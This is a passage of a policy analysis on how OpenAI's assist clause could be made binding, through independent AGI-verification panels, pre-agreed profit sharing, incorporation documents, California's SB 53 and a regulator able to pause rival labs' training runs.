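Outside judges could remove the largest weakness of the assist clause, and OpenAI has already accepted them in its contract with Microsoft. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim. The arrangement was never tested, because the AGI provision appeared to end on April 27, 2026 (Willison, 2026). A similar panel could decide which projects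 qualify for assistance and how close they are to AGI, if companies let it see their unreleased models.

Companies could also sign the agreement before anyone knew who would be ahead. Each would promise to assist whichever company the panel named, and that company would owe the others a share of its profits. This would reduce the cost of stepping aside and give investors a reason to accept it. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose less by helping Anthropic than OpenAI would. Such a contract would need clearance from the antitrust authorities, who could reasonably suspect that the companies were dividing up a market. The panel, the profit shares and an end date would have to be public.

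OpenAI could make its promise more binding by putting the clause in its certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain suggests. It could also use California's SB 53, which penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with such laws, which Not For Private Gain considers a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI added the assist clause to the new framework, ignoring the clause could lead to a fine, but the maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter a company of its size.

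A law that applied to every frontier developer would do more than pledges. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to prove their systems safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. A regulator with that power could order the companies behind the leader to pause their training runs while it examined the leader's model. The companies would not have to agree among themselves, so the antitrust risk would be much smaller, and none would have to admit that a competitor was more trustworthy. The regulator could not make one company's researchers work for another, but most of the extra time comes from rivals stopping rather than helping.
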